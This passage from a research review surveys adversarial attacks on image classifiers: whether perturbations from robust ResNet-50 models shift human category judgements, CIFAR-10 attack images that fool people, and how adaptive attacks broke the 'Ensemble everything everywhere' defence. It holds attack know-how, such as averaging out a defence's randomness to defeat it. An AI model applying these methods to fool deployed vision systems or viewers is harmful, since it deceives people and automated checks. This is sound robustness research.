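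The same example explains what the perturbations look like. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is large only in the parts of the input that affect the model's answer. The averaging model's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 numbers and resembles noise, while the robust model's is concentrated on the one number that carries a clear signal. On this account, adversarial training on photographs removes the model's reliance on faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't use, so the gradient points towards features that people do use. When Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of real image classifiers, those of the robust models matched what people see in the pictures much better.

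Ilyas and colleagues took the idea further in 2019. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) summarises their view that adversarial perturbations are non-robust features that a network learned because they were useful for accuracy, rather than bugs. On this view, a model that changes its answer after an invisible perturbation has responded to a pattern that does predict the label in its training data.

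In the artificial data, a feature is robust if a small change can't reverse it. Concluding that people use the same features requires a further assumption. Tsipras and colleagues argued that the perturbation budget contains changes that people ignore, so a model trained to ignore them should come closer to human vision. But two systems can ignore the same changes and still rely on different features. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) separates a model's tolerance of perturbations from its alignment with human perception. A model may tolerate larger perturbations while successful attacks still miss the features people use to recognise the object. Recognisable features in a perturbation also don't prove that a model is robust. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports finding them in perturbations from ordinary attacks, and they can appear with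 defences that later fail.

### Attacks on robust models, shown to people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether perturbations that change a model's answers also change people's. They perturbed photographs using each of four versions of the ResNet-50 classifier as a guide, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

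The researchers recruited 119 people online. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. People could take as long as they liked to choose. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which let the researchers estimate how often each person pressed a button at random and correct the results for this.

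In the disruption condition, the perturbation pushed the guide model away from the correct category, no matter which one replaced it. In the targeted condition, it pushed the model towards one of the other eight categories, chosen in advance.

At a budget of 30, disruptive perturbations guided by the model trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers off the original category. Targeted perturbations made people choose the intended category 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%, and someone looking at a clear photograph of a dog would presumably answer "fish" much less often. Perturbations of the same size guided by the undefended model barely disrupted people's answers and did not steer them toward the intended category.

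Unlike SCOOTER, this experiment had an undefended model for comparison. The starting pictures, the perturbation budget and the task were the same, and only the guide model's training differed, so the size of the perturbation alone can't explain the effect. The mere presence of the target in the picture can't explain it either, because blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget did not shift people's answers.

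The targeted effect also occurred with other starting pictures. It was 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise, although the images made from noise often looked unconvincing for some categories. Follow-up tests of disruption gave similar results with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the disruption was not simply a result of brief viewing.

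| Training budget (ℓ2) | Disruption of people's answers | Budget at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Very weak | Never reached |
| 1 | Weaker than for training at 3 | Beyond the tested range |
| 3 | About 90% at a budget of 30 | 9 |
| 10 | Weaker than for training at 3 at the same budget | 11 |

Per unit of budget, perturbations made against the model trained at 10 disrupted people less than those made against the model trained at 3, so the effect on people did not keep growing with the strength of the defence. This is evidence against the idea that every increase in robustness makes attacks target human perception more precisely. It doesn't mean that successful attacks on the model trained at 10 are harder to see, because an attacker may need a larger budget to fool it.

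Gaziv and colleagues found that targeted perturbations from models trained against ℓ∞ changes worked significantly less well on people than those from ℓ2-trained models. The most striking results may therefore not apply to the many defences trained against ℓ∞ changes.

### The gap between the model and the viewer

Gaziv and colleagues also measured how closely people matched the model. Because they could not attack a human visual system directly, they compared people with a second model of the same type, trained from a different random start, rather than with the guide model. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the second model did before their answers changed at the same rate.

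Some altered pictures change the model's answer while people still name the original object, and an attacker who wants to fool only the model can use these. An attacker with access to the guide model can probably find more of them, because a perturbation usually works best on the model it was made for. The attacker can also stop altering a picture as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. The pictures made at a budget of 30, ten times the budget used in training, were altered well past that point, so the 90% figure doesn't describe the smallest changes that would have fooled the model.

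### What "low-norm" means to a viewer

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "low-norm", which is easy to read as "hard to see". Their pictures have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values, and every value runs from 0 to 1. A budget of 30 therefore allows a root-mean-square change of

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 levels out of 255. The attacker can spread this evenly or concentrate it. Changing every value by 20 levels uses up about as much of the budget as changing a quarter of them by 40. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 could reach an ℓ2 size of at most 12 on the same picture.

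The researchers chose 30 because people can still recognise objects after random noise of that size is added. But people can notice noise that doesn't stop them recognising the object. Grain of 20 levels, for example, would show up clearly on a blue sky, yet nobody would mistake the bird in front of it. Another reason for calling the budget low is that two photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 is small by comparison, but 130 is the distance to a completely different picture.

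The experiment doesn't show whether the changes were conspicuous, because nobody asked the participants whether the pictures looked altered. When a perturbation makes most viewers see a fish instead of a dog, they would surely notice the difference if they had both versions. But a viewer with only the altered version might take it for an ordinary fish, a strange photograph or an obvious fake. In all three cases, the attack has failed if the attacker needs people to keep seeing a dog. Which case it is would matter to someone who wants to deceive the viewer as well as the classifier. Gaziv and colleagues warn that malicious actors might use such methods to disrupt people's perception.

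### Smaller effects from undefended models

Perturbations from undefended models can influence people too, but the effects are much smaller and harder to detect. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed each perturbation to fool ten models at once. They placed a layer in front of the models that blurred the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two similar categories, such as cat and dog.

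Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation budget of 32/255 so that people could notice the change on the screen but would still see the same object if they had unlimited time. They wanted to know whether this visible change would push people's answers in the same direction as the model's.

To separate this effect from ordinary damage to the picture, they also added the same perturbations upside down, which kept their strength but broke their match with the picture. People made more mistakes with the matched perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but marginal for spiders and snakes. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the matched version.

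Another test used pictures that contained neither of the two options, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. At a slightly higher budget of 40/255, people chose the attack's target category more than half the time in all three groups. Noise might make people guess, but it wouldn't bias their guesses towards the target category.

Elsayed and colleagues report that the pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they wanted. Their evidence was informal, including an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a later test without a time limit, in which 50 people sorting cats and dogs made mistakes on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. They accept that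 the perturbations may simply have covered up useful details.

Their main experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. In the most informative version, the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette, and the attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In separate blocks, people saw the same pairs and chose the more truck-like picture. People's answers shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the picture that looked worse.

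At 2/255, people's choices agreed with the attack 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that was not used to make the perturbations. If people either sensed the signal or guessed, they sensed it in about one trial in 25. Such a small effect showed up reliably only because the experiment had 389 participants.

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer's (2024) account for Google DeepMind, reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. Even at 16/255, people who had to name a single altered picture made relatively few mistakes. A perturbation can therefore bias a forced choice without changing the category people see and without their knowing what influenced them.

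In a control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people perceived matched perturbations as more distorting than their mirror images. Mirroring leaves every norm unchanged, so the visible difference came entirely from how the perturbation fitted the picture. Among undefended models, people more often chose pictures made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, than those made with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations contained stronger edges.

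### Are people subject to adversarial examples?

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think it very unlikely that people have adversarial examples in the sense used for machines, where a tiny perturbation can turn an arbitrary picture into an arbitrary other category. A standard ResNet-50 classified a picture of bananas as a crocodile after an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.01. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile, because people rely on shape and a tiny perturbation can't change an object's outline. They say the conjecture could be disproved by having people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after seeing the picture at the centre of their gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

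Wichmann and Geirhos object to reading the study by Elsayed and colleagues as a counterexample. The paired categories resembled each other, the pictures extended into peripheral vision, and the viewing time was so short that people classified only about 75% correctly to begin with. Wichmann and Geirhos consider this design a sensible way to study small effects but a poor guide to normal vision.

Gaziv and colleagues avoided several of these problems. Their pictures were smaller and stayed on screen longer, and the changes moved people's answers between quite different animals, but they did not meet the size condition. On one of their pictures, a change limited to 0.01 per value has an ℓ2 size of at most 3.9, about an eighth of 30. The "crocodile conjecture" and the 60% result can both be true, and much of the apparent conflict comes from different ideas of what counts as small.

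Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and they reject the common requirement that it be imperceptible. A change that alters what a person calls a picture must also alter what the person perceives, so the requirement would rule out human adversarial examples by definition. When people see a picture only briefly, a longer look can show that their first answer was wrong. But if most people go on seeing a fish where the original showed a dog, it is hard to say whether the picture has fooled them or has become a picture of a fish. If it has become a picture of a fish, a model that answers "fish" is correct, which is how Bartoldson and colleagues interpret some apparent failures on CIFAR-10.

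Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, raise a problem with forced-choice experiments. They reanalysed *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), which reported that people could often work out the labels a model would give to patterns that looked like no object. With 48 labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the model more often than chance, but two matches out of 48 were enough to count as agreement. The average participant matched the model on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. By the same method, blindfolded participants would have produced an agreement rate of 45%.

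Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers that participants could choose from. One picture showed a bright orange curve that the model confidently classified as a volcano. "Volcano" may be the only label that fits when the alternatives are random, but it has no obvious advantage over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the model 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were competing labels, where chance was 25%. People had apparently been making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes.

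This criticism predates the experiment of Gaziv and colleagues and concerns a different kind of picture, but it is worth applying to their results. In the disruption condition, people had no button for "can't tell", so some of the 90% may have seen only a damaged picture and picked an animal. The targeted result is harder to dismiss because it counted only choices of one particular animal out of nine, with the original still among the options. A greenish tinge might still steer a guess towards "frog", and asking people to name the pictures freely would show how much of the 60% came from such cues.

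### Newer robust models and human categories

Gaziv and colleagues' results come mainly from one architecture, ResNet-50. More recent studies have tested related claims, with mixed results, but have not repeated the nine-way naming task with newer models.

Two studies support the link between robustness and human perception. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated varied images that leave part of a network's response unchanged, and people recognised the images made with an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 significantly better than those made with a standard version. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text. Adversarially trained versions of its image encoder did better than ordinary ones at predicting which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third, without any training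 on such judgements, so they could serve as perceptual metrics.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) suggests that the link between human alignment and robustness depends heavily on how alignment is measured. In a comparison across many vision models, the six human-alignment benchmarks with the strongest positive correlation with robust accuracy all measured how models respond to texture. But people name objects mainly by shape, and according to Wichmann and Geirhos, even adversarially trained models depend on texture much more than people do.

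*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. The study used four strong classifiers, two convolutional and two based on self-attention, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. An image generator produced pictures on which two of the models disagreed sharply, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "garbage truck". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Because the pictures were not altered versions of originals, the study measured whether people and models share categories, not how noticeable a change is.

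People largely agreed with one another, and the majority answer of the other viewers predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Each of the four models agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model.

Those last figures are not as bad as they sound, because the average over the four models had to be 50%. The two models in a pair always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The experiment could still have singled out one model as the most human-like. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a model that shared people's categories scored about 86% to 88%, but none of the real models came close. The researchers also tested 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed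 with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, higher robust accuracy was not significantly associated with better agreement with participants.

Reznik and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier results by pointing out that adversarial training constrains a model only within a small distance of natural photographs. Beyond that distance, the training doesn't constrain where the model draws the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck". The different norm may also play a part, since ℓ∞-trained models were much less effective at steering people in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust model's gradient can therefore lead to changes that people recognise, even though the same kind of model confidently misnames other object-like pictures on which people agree. An attacker who isn't limited to a small perturbation of a particular photograph could look for pictures that the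 model misnames in this way.

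## Benchmark images that fool both the model and people

Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers with perturbations far larger than those used to train their guide model. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can also change what people see, using the images that fooled their best model.

### A score that levels off near 90%

The model is a convolutional network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples, most of them made by image generators. It correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 unaltered test images. Its accuracy fell to 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks.

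To see how much further computing power could push this figure, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out more than 200 training runs and fitted formulas to the results. For generated pictures of perfect quality, their main formula reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow, but E remains. The fit put E at 0.48. A separate straight-line fit converts loss into accuracy under attack:

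accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With a loss of 0.48, this gives about 90%, however much computing power anyone spends.

There is stronger evidence that a ceiling exists than for its exact height. No model in the study came near 90%, so that estimate lies far outside the data. A more flexible formula put E at 0.52, which converts to about 87%. The main formula levels off at about 84% if the pictures are only as good as those from one of the study's better generators, rather than perfect.

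A fitted curve doesn't show why the loss stops falling. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attack images no longer showed the object named in their label, so people and models could classify them correctly only by luck.

### How the raters judged the images

AutoAttack fooled the model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 sorted the altered versions into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled each original after seeing its altered version.

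The researchers counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one of the people gave that label with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid ones make up 28% of the model's failures and 7.3% of the whole test set.

In about 280 of the invalid pictures (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive because they clearly show an object of the wrong class. Some had gained features of birds, deer or dogs. The other invalid pictures were ambiguous because the original object had become warped or hard to make out and nothing else had clearly replaced it.

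The rule can wrongly pass or fail a picture. Four raters guessing at random would choose the right label at least twice on about 5% of pictures, so a few unreadable ones probably passed. A picture also passes if one person confidently sees the original horse while the other two confidently see a dog, but it fails if the only rater who recognised the horse was unsure.

The raters only named objects, so a "valid" picture may still be conspicuous.

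### Rebuilding the two scores

On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 altered pictures correctly, or 64%. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 pictures, on which the model had withstood the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of them right, which gives 7,371 + 1,675 = 9,046 correct answers out of 10,000. The table shows the parts of this sum, with the human counts calculated from the published percentages.

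| | Model | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 7,371 pictures where the attack failed | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) |
| Correct on the 1,902 valid pictures | 0 | about 1,574 |
| Correct on the 727 invalid pictures | 0 | about 101 |
| Score on all 10,000 pictures | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Score without the invalid pictures | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The human estimate of 90.46% assumes that people would name all 7,371 pictures correctly. If they misnamed 5% of them, it would drop to about 87%. The comparison also favours people because the images were generated with AutoAttack to fool the model. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool humans.

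They also point out that the human figure of 90.46% is close to the ceiling in their scaling laws. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers depend on generous assumptions. The human figure also comes from images made to attack a model with 74% robust accuracy, and a model near the ceiling would fail on different images.

Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score by nearly six points to 79.49% (7,371 / 9,273), still 17 points below the average person's. Invalid images explain only a minority of the model's failures. In the other 72%, a perturbation within 8/255 fooled one of the most robust models ever trained on CIFAR-10, while at least one rater could still name the object. This suggests that a perturbation can defeat a strong defence without changing the image's category.

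Even the 79.49% figure may overstate the model's robustness. AutoAttack searches for perturbations that make the model answer wrongly, without trying to keep the object recognisable. When it makes a horse look like a dog, a different perturbation of the same picture might have fooled the model and left the horse recognisable. Removing the picture from the benchmark assumes that no such perturbation exists, but the researchers didn't search for one.

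### How much of the human error the attack caused

People misname some unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures because each is only 32 by 32 pixels. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found that five raters named 85% of unaltered pictures correctly, though this figure comes from only 40 judgements.

The 2,629 pictures were also harder than average. The model misclassified about 632 of the 10,000 test pictures without any attack, and under the usual scoring these also count as failures under attack. If that scoring was used here, the model had already misclassified the original versions of nearly a quarter of the pictures the raters saw.

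The raters also labeled the originals, so the two causes of error can be separated. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, and at least 21% lower for every rater. They don't say whether these drops are in percentage points or relative to accuracy on the originals, so the table covers both.

| | If 25% means percentage points | If 25% means a proportion |
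|---|---|---|
| People's errors on the originals | 11% | 15% |
| People's errors on the altered pictures | 36% | 36% |
| Share of those errors due to the attack | about 69% | about 58% |
| Cost of the attack over the whole test set | 6.6 points | 5.6 points |

The attack therefore caused roughly 60% to 70% of the errors, or about 6% of all pictures in the test set, compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' headline estimate of 10%. The direct count of invalid pictures, 7.3%, is closer to 6%, but may include some that were unreadable before the attack.

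The study's design may have inflated the share of errors attributed to the attack. Raters saw each altered picture before the original, so the original may have seemed easier because it gave them a second try. The three raters also belonged to the research group and knew both CIFAR-10 and the study's purpose, and they were too few to show how much ordinary viewers would vary. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

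### Later scores and later checks on people

The best CIFAR-10 scores have risen only slightly since then. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the top score from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining the model. The method averages each internal feature over the training data, then replaces values close to that average with the average itself. Small fluctuations around the average carry little information about the object, but an attacker can exploit them.

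In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported that a network based on self-attention correctly classified 74.97% of perturbed pictures and 95.76% of unaltered ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 98 models listed for this perturbation budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The highest score was still 75.28%, but the newest models on the list date from 2024.

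These scores all count invalid images as failures. The 727 invalid images can't be subtracted from the newer models' failures, because AutoAttack makes new images for each model.

There is little evidence from other viewers. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing attack images with changes within 8/255 to a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university. The audience chose from a limited set of classes and agreed with the attack's target label. This supports the finding that changes of this size can alter the category people see, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part or how often they agreed. A short list of options can also make a weak resemblance look like recognition, as Dujmović and colleagues showed with the "volcano" picture.

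*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people identified perturbed images more than half the time at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and above, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The test measured only whether people could detect the perturbations, so it doesn't show how many images are invalid.

### When people see a change and the model does not respond

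Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among those the model misclassified. Some of the 7,371 images that it classified "correctly" might also have come to look like something else. If people see a dog in an image labeled "horse", a model that answers "horse" is still scored as correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this kind of error. They distinguish two ways in which a model f can fail when an attacker adds a perturbation δ within the budget:

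- Excessive sensitivity: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), although people still see the original object.
- Excessive invariance: f(x + δ) = f(x), although people now see a different object.

Robust accuracy is meant to measure excessive sensitivity. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues described the opposite problem, excessive invariance. They looked for inputs that people would label differently but that produced the same response in one of the model's internal layers, and they set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues later looked at the model's final answer instead and limited the size of the change. Without that limit the attack would be trivial, because any ordinary picture of an 8 that the model calls a 3 would count as an altered 3.

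They argue that there is a trade-off between two failures, and that no choice of training budget (the largest change the defender trains against) rules out both. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people see a different object in a given picture. Because norms match human perception badly, there will usually be some harmless change larger than ε*. If the defender trains the model against changes up to ε* or less, that larger change may still fool it. If the defender trains beyond ε*, the model learns to ignore the change that turned the picture into a different object.

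Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird clearly recognisable. A model that must give the same answer for every change of that size has to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

A better measure of distance would ease the problem. A perfect measure would always put pictures of the same object closer together than pictures of different objects, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

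### The trade-off in handwritten digits

The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models already withstood large perturbations. A program altered 100 images to resemble a different digit, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave the image the same new label.

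With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the human editor on 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. The researchers then took the digits that people now read differently and measured how often several models gave the new answer.

| Model | Agreement with people, budget 0.3 | Agreement with people, budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
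| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust model | 0% | 8% |

The undefended model did poorly, and the defended models did much worse. The percentages come from fairly small sets of digits, but a further test showed the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4. Models with larger budgets resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less often on the changed digits. Even a model trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than the undefended one.

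They also tested a certified model, whose designers had proved that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when people no longer saw the original digit.

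Models can become this rigid without losing accuracy on ordinary digits because the training data leave out most of the shapes between one digit and another. The data also contain crude clues that small changes can't remove. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, though it isn't what defines an 8. Training with small rotations and shifts reduced the reliance on such clues, but models trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than the undefended model did.

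In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear in natural pictures once models became robust enough. The deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 models have reached that point at a budget of 8/255. In these 280 or so pictures, a change within the budget made people see a different object, so ε* is smaller than the budget. A model with perfect robust accuracy would have to keep the original labels for all of these pictures, and most viewers would judge those labels wrong.

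Adversarial training may already push models in this direction. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that their weaker training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. The model would have learned to call such a picture a horse.

### When the object disappears

In the digit experiment, people saw a different digit. Borji studied a more extreme case, in which the model keeps its original, correct answer even though people can't recognise anything in the image. He required each perturbation to have at least a given ℓ2 size, whereas the usual budget sets a maximum. Five raters then chose among the CIFAR-10 classes or answered "cannot tell".

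| ℓ2 size of the change | People correct | "Cannot tell" | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 7% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 100% |

Each row with an altered picture summarises only 12 to 23 judgements, so the intermediate figures are rough, but the drop at the largest sizes is too steep to be explained by the small sample. People did about as badly on random noise of the same size, so these perturbations did not especially confuse them. Unlike the noise, however, the perturbations left the model certain of its answers.

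The changes are much larger than those in the usual benchmark. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of only 1.7. People did well with changes of 2.5 in Borji's pilot, but the smaller perturbations in Bartoldson and colleagues' study often misled them. However, the two studies used different pictures, and Bartoldson's were harder.

Borji also ran the attack against an adversarially trained model with 45% robust accuracy. The model's prediction stayed the same on every picture, even at the largest size. Across the defences he tested, robust accuracy had almost no correlation with resistance to this attack. These results don't contradict the trade-off Tramèr and colleagues found, because the undefended model's predictions never changed either, so a defence could not have made that result worse.

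Detectors that rely on the model's confidence flagged none of the pictures, even though most viewers could no longer tell what the pictures showed. A detector that compared the model's internal features with those of ordinary pictures caught all of them at first, but caught none after Borji adapted the attack to keep those features close to normal. The model still gave its original answer at least 99% of the time under the adapted attack.

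## A defence whose attack images looked meaningful but which failed

Attacks on adversarially trained models often produce changes that people recognise, but such changes don't prove that a model is robust. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) adopted the working hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it produce recognisable changes, and presented a defence that seemed to confirm this. A stronger attack later removed most of the defence's apparent robustness.

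### How the defence works

The defence makes copies of the picture at four resolutions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The model reads the four copies as one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision, in which the eye moves constantly and sees the same object at varying sharpness. A perturbation has to work on the blurred copies as well as the sharp one, whatever noise and shifts the defence applies.

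The defence also uses predictions from inside the network. A deep network processes a picture in a series of layers and normally takes its answer from the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, and then attacked the network's final answer. When the attack changed that answer from "dog" to "car", only the classifiers on the last few layers were fooled, and most of the earlier ones still answered "dog". Combining the layers' predictions should therefore force an attacker to fool many layers at once.

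Fort and Lakshminarayanan devised a rule called CrossMax for combining the layers' scores, because one badly fooled layer could outweigh the rest in an average. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes the median of each class's resulting scores, or the third highest when combining the layers of one model.

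| | Dog | Car | Dog, after subtraction | Car, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 7.3 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

The average gives "car" because of layer C alone, while CrossMax gives "dog". The second subtraction has no effect here because the highest remaining score in each class is already 0. The rule is inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one very high bid does not set the price.

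### The scores and the pictures

The best version without adversarial training combined three such models. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The best published scores at the time, both from adversarially trained models, were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 (Bartoldson and colleagues) and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Adding a little adversarial training raised the new defence's scores to 78% and 51%. Its CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 test pictures, so the 72% (92 pictures) has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

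One attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's models turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Another turned a white cloud into snow on a mountain, and a third made an elephant green and spikier until it resembled a dinosaur. When an attack started from a plain grey square, it drew recognisable objects. The same procedure produced noise on an ordinary model and only suggestive patterns on a leading adversarially trained one.

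Most of these changes were far larger than the defence's test budget. The attacks on the pear, the cloud and the elephant could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, and one that turned a bicycle into a snake had a limit of 64/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also describe subtler successful attacks on their most robust ensemble, such as one that gave a crab something like a mushroom's stalk. They judged all these resemblances by eye.

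The pictures made the high scores easier to believe. Many earlier defences had scored well only because they obfuscated their gradients, but if an attack can produce an apple on a grey square, the model's gradients seem usable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also compared variants of their combining rule and concluded that the rule was very unlikely to be hiding gradients by accident.

However, in the same work, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also obtained recognisable images from seven ordinary pretrained classifiers by changing how the attack built its perturbation. They combined coarse and fine patterns and added random noise and shifts during the search. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Advanced correctly named the object in all eight images tested. The defence builds the same ingredients, several resolutions with noise and shifts, into the model itself. Attacks on it may therefore produce recognisable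 objects for much the same reason, even if the model is easy to fool.

### What a stronger attack found

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained models with the code that Fort and Lakshminarayanan released. Under AutoAttack, these models scored 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, about what the code was expected to achieve. The researchers then checked whether AutoAttack was a reliable test of this defence.

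One check involved retraining the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example close by. The attack used in the original evaluation found it only 60% of the time. Since the attack missed so many examples that were known to exist, its failure to find one in the original model is weak evidence that none exists.

In another check, they plotted how the loss changed as they moved a picture in different directions. The plot was full of spikes, which vanished when they held the defence's random choices constant. Averaging over many random choices revealed broad slopes with small spikes. Randomness was one reason the first attacks were misdirected, since the gradient pointed in a different direction each time.

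In CrossMax, a class's score depends on whichever layer ranks third for that class, and even a small change to the picture can change which layer that is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this as a strength. It does hinder attacks that follow the gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist, and a better search can find them.

Zhang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that averaged out the defence's randomness and avoided CrossMax's misleading gradients. They tested the attacks on 100 images from each dataset, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

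| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A standard attack, run for longer | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The better of two adaptive attacks on each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

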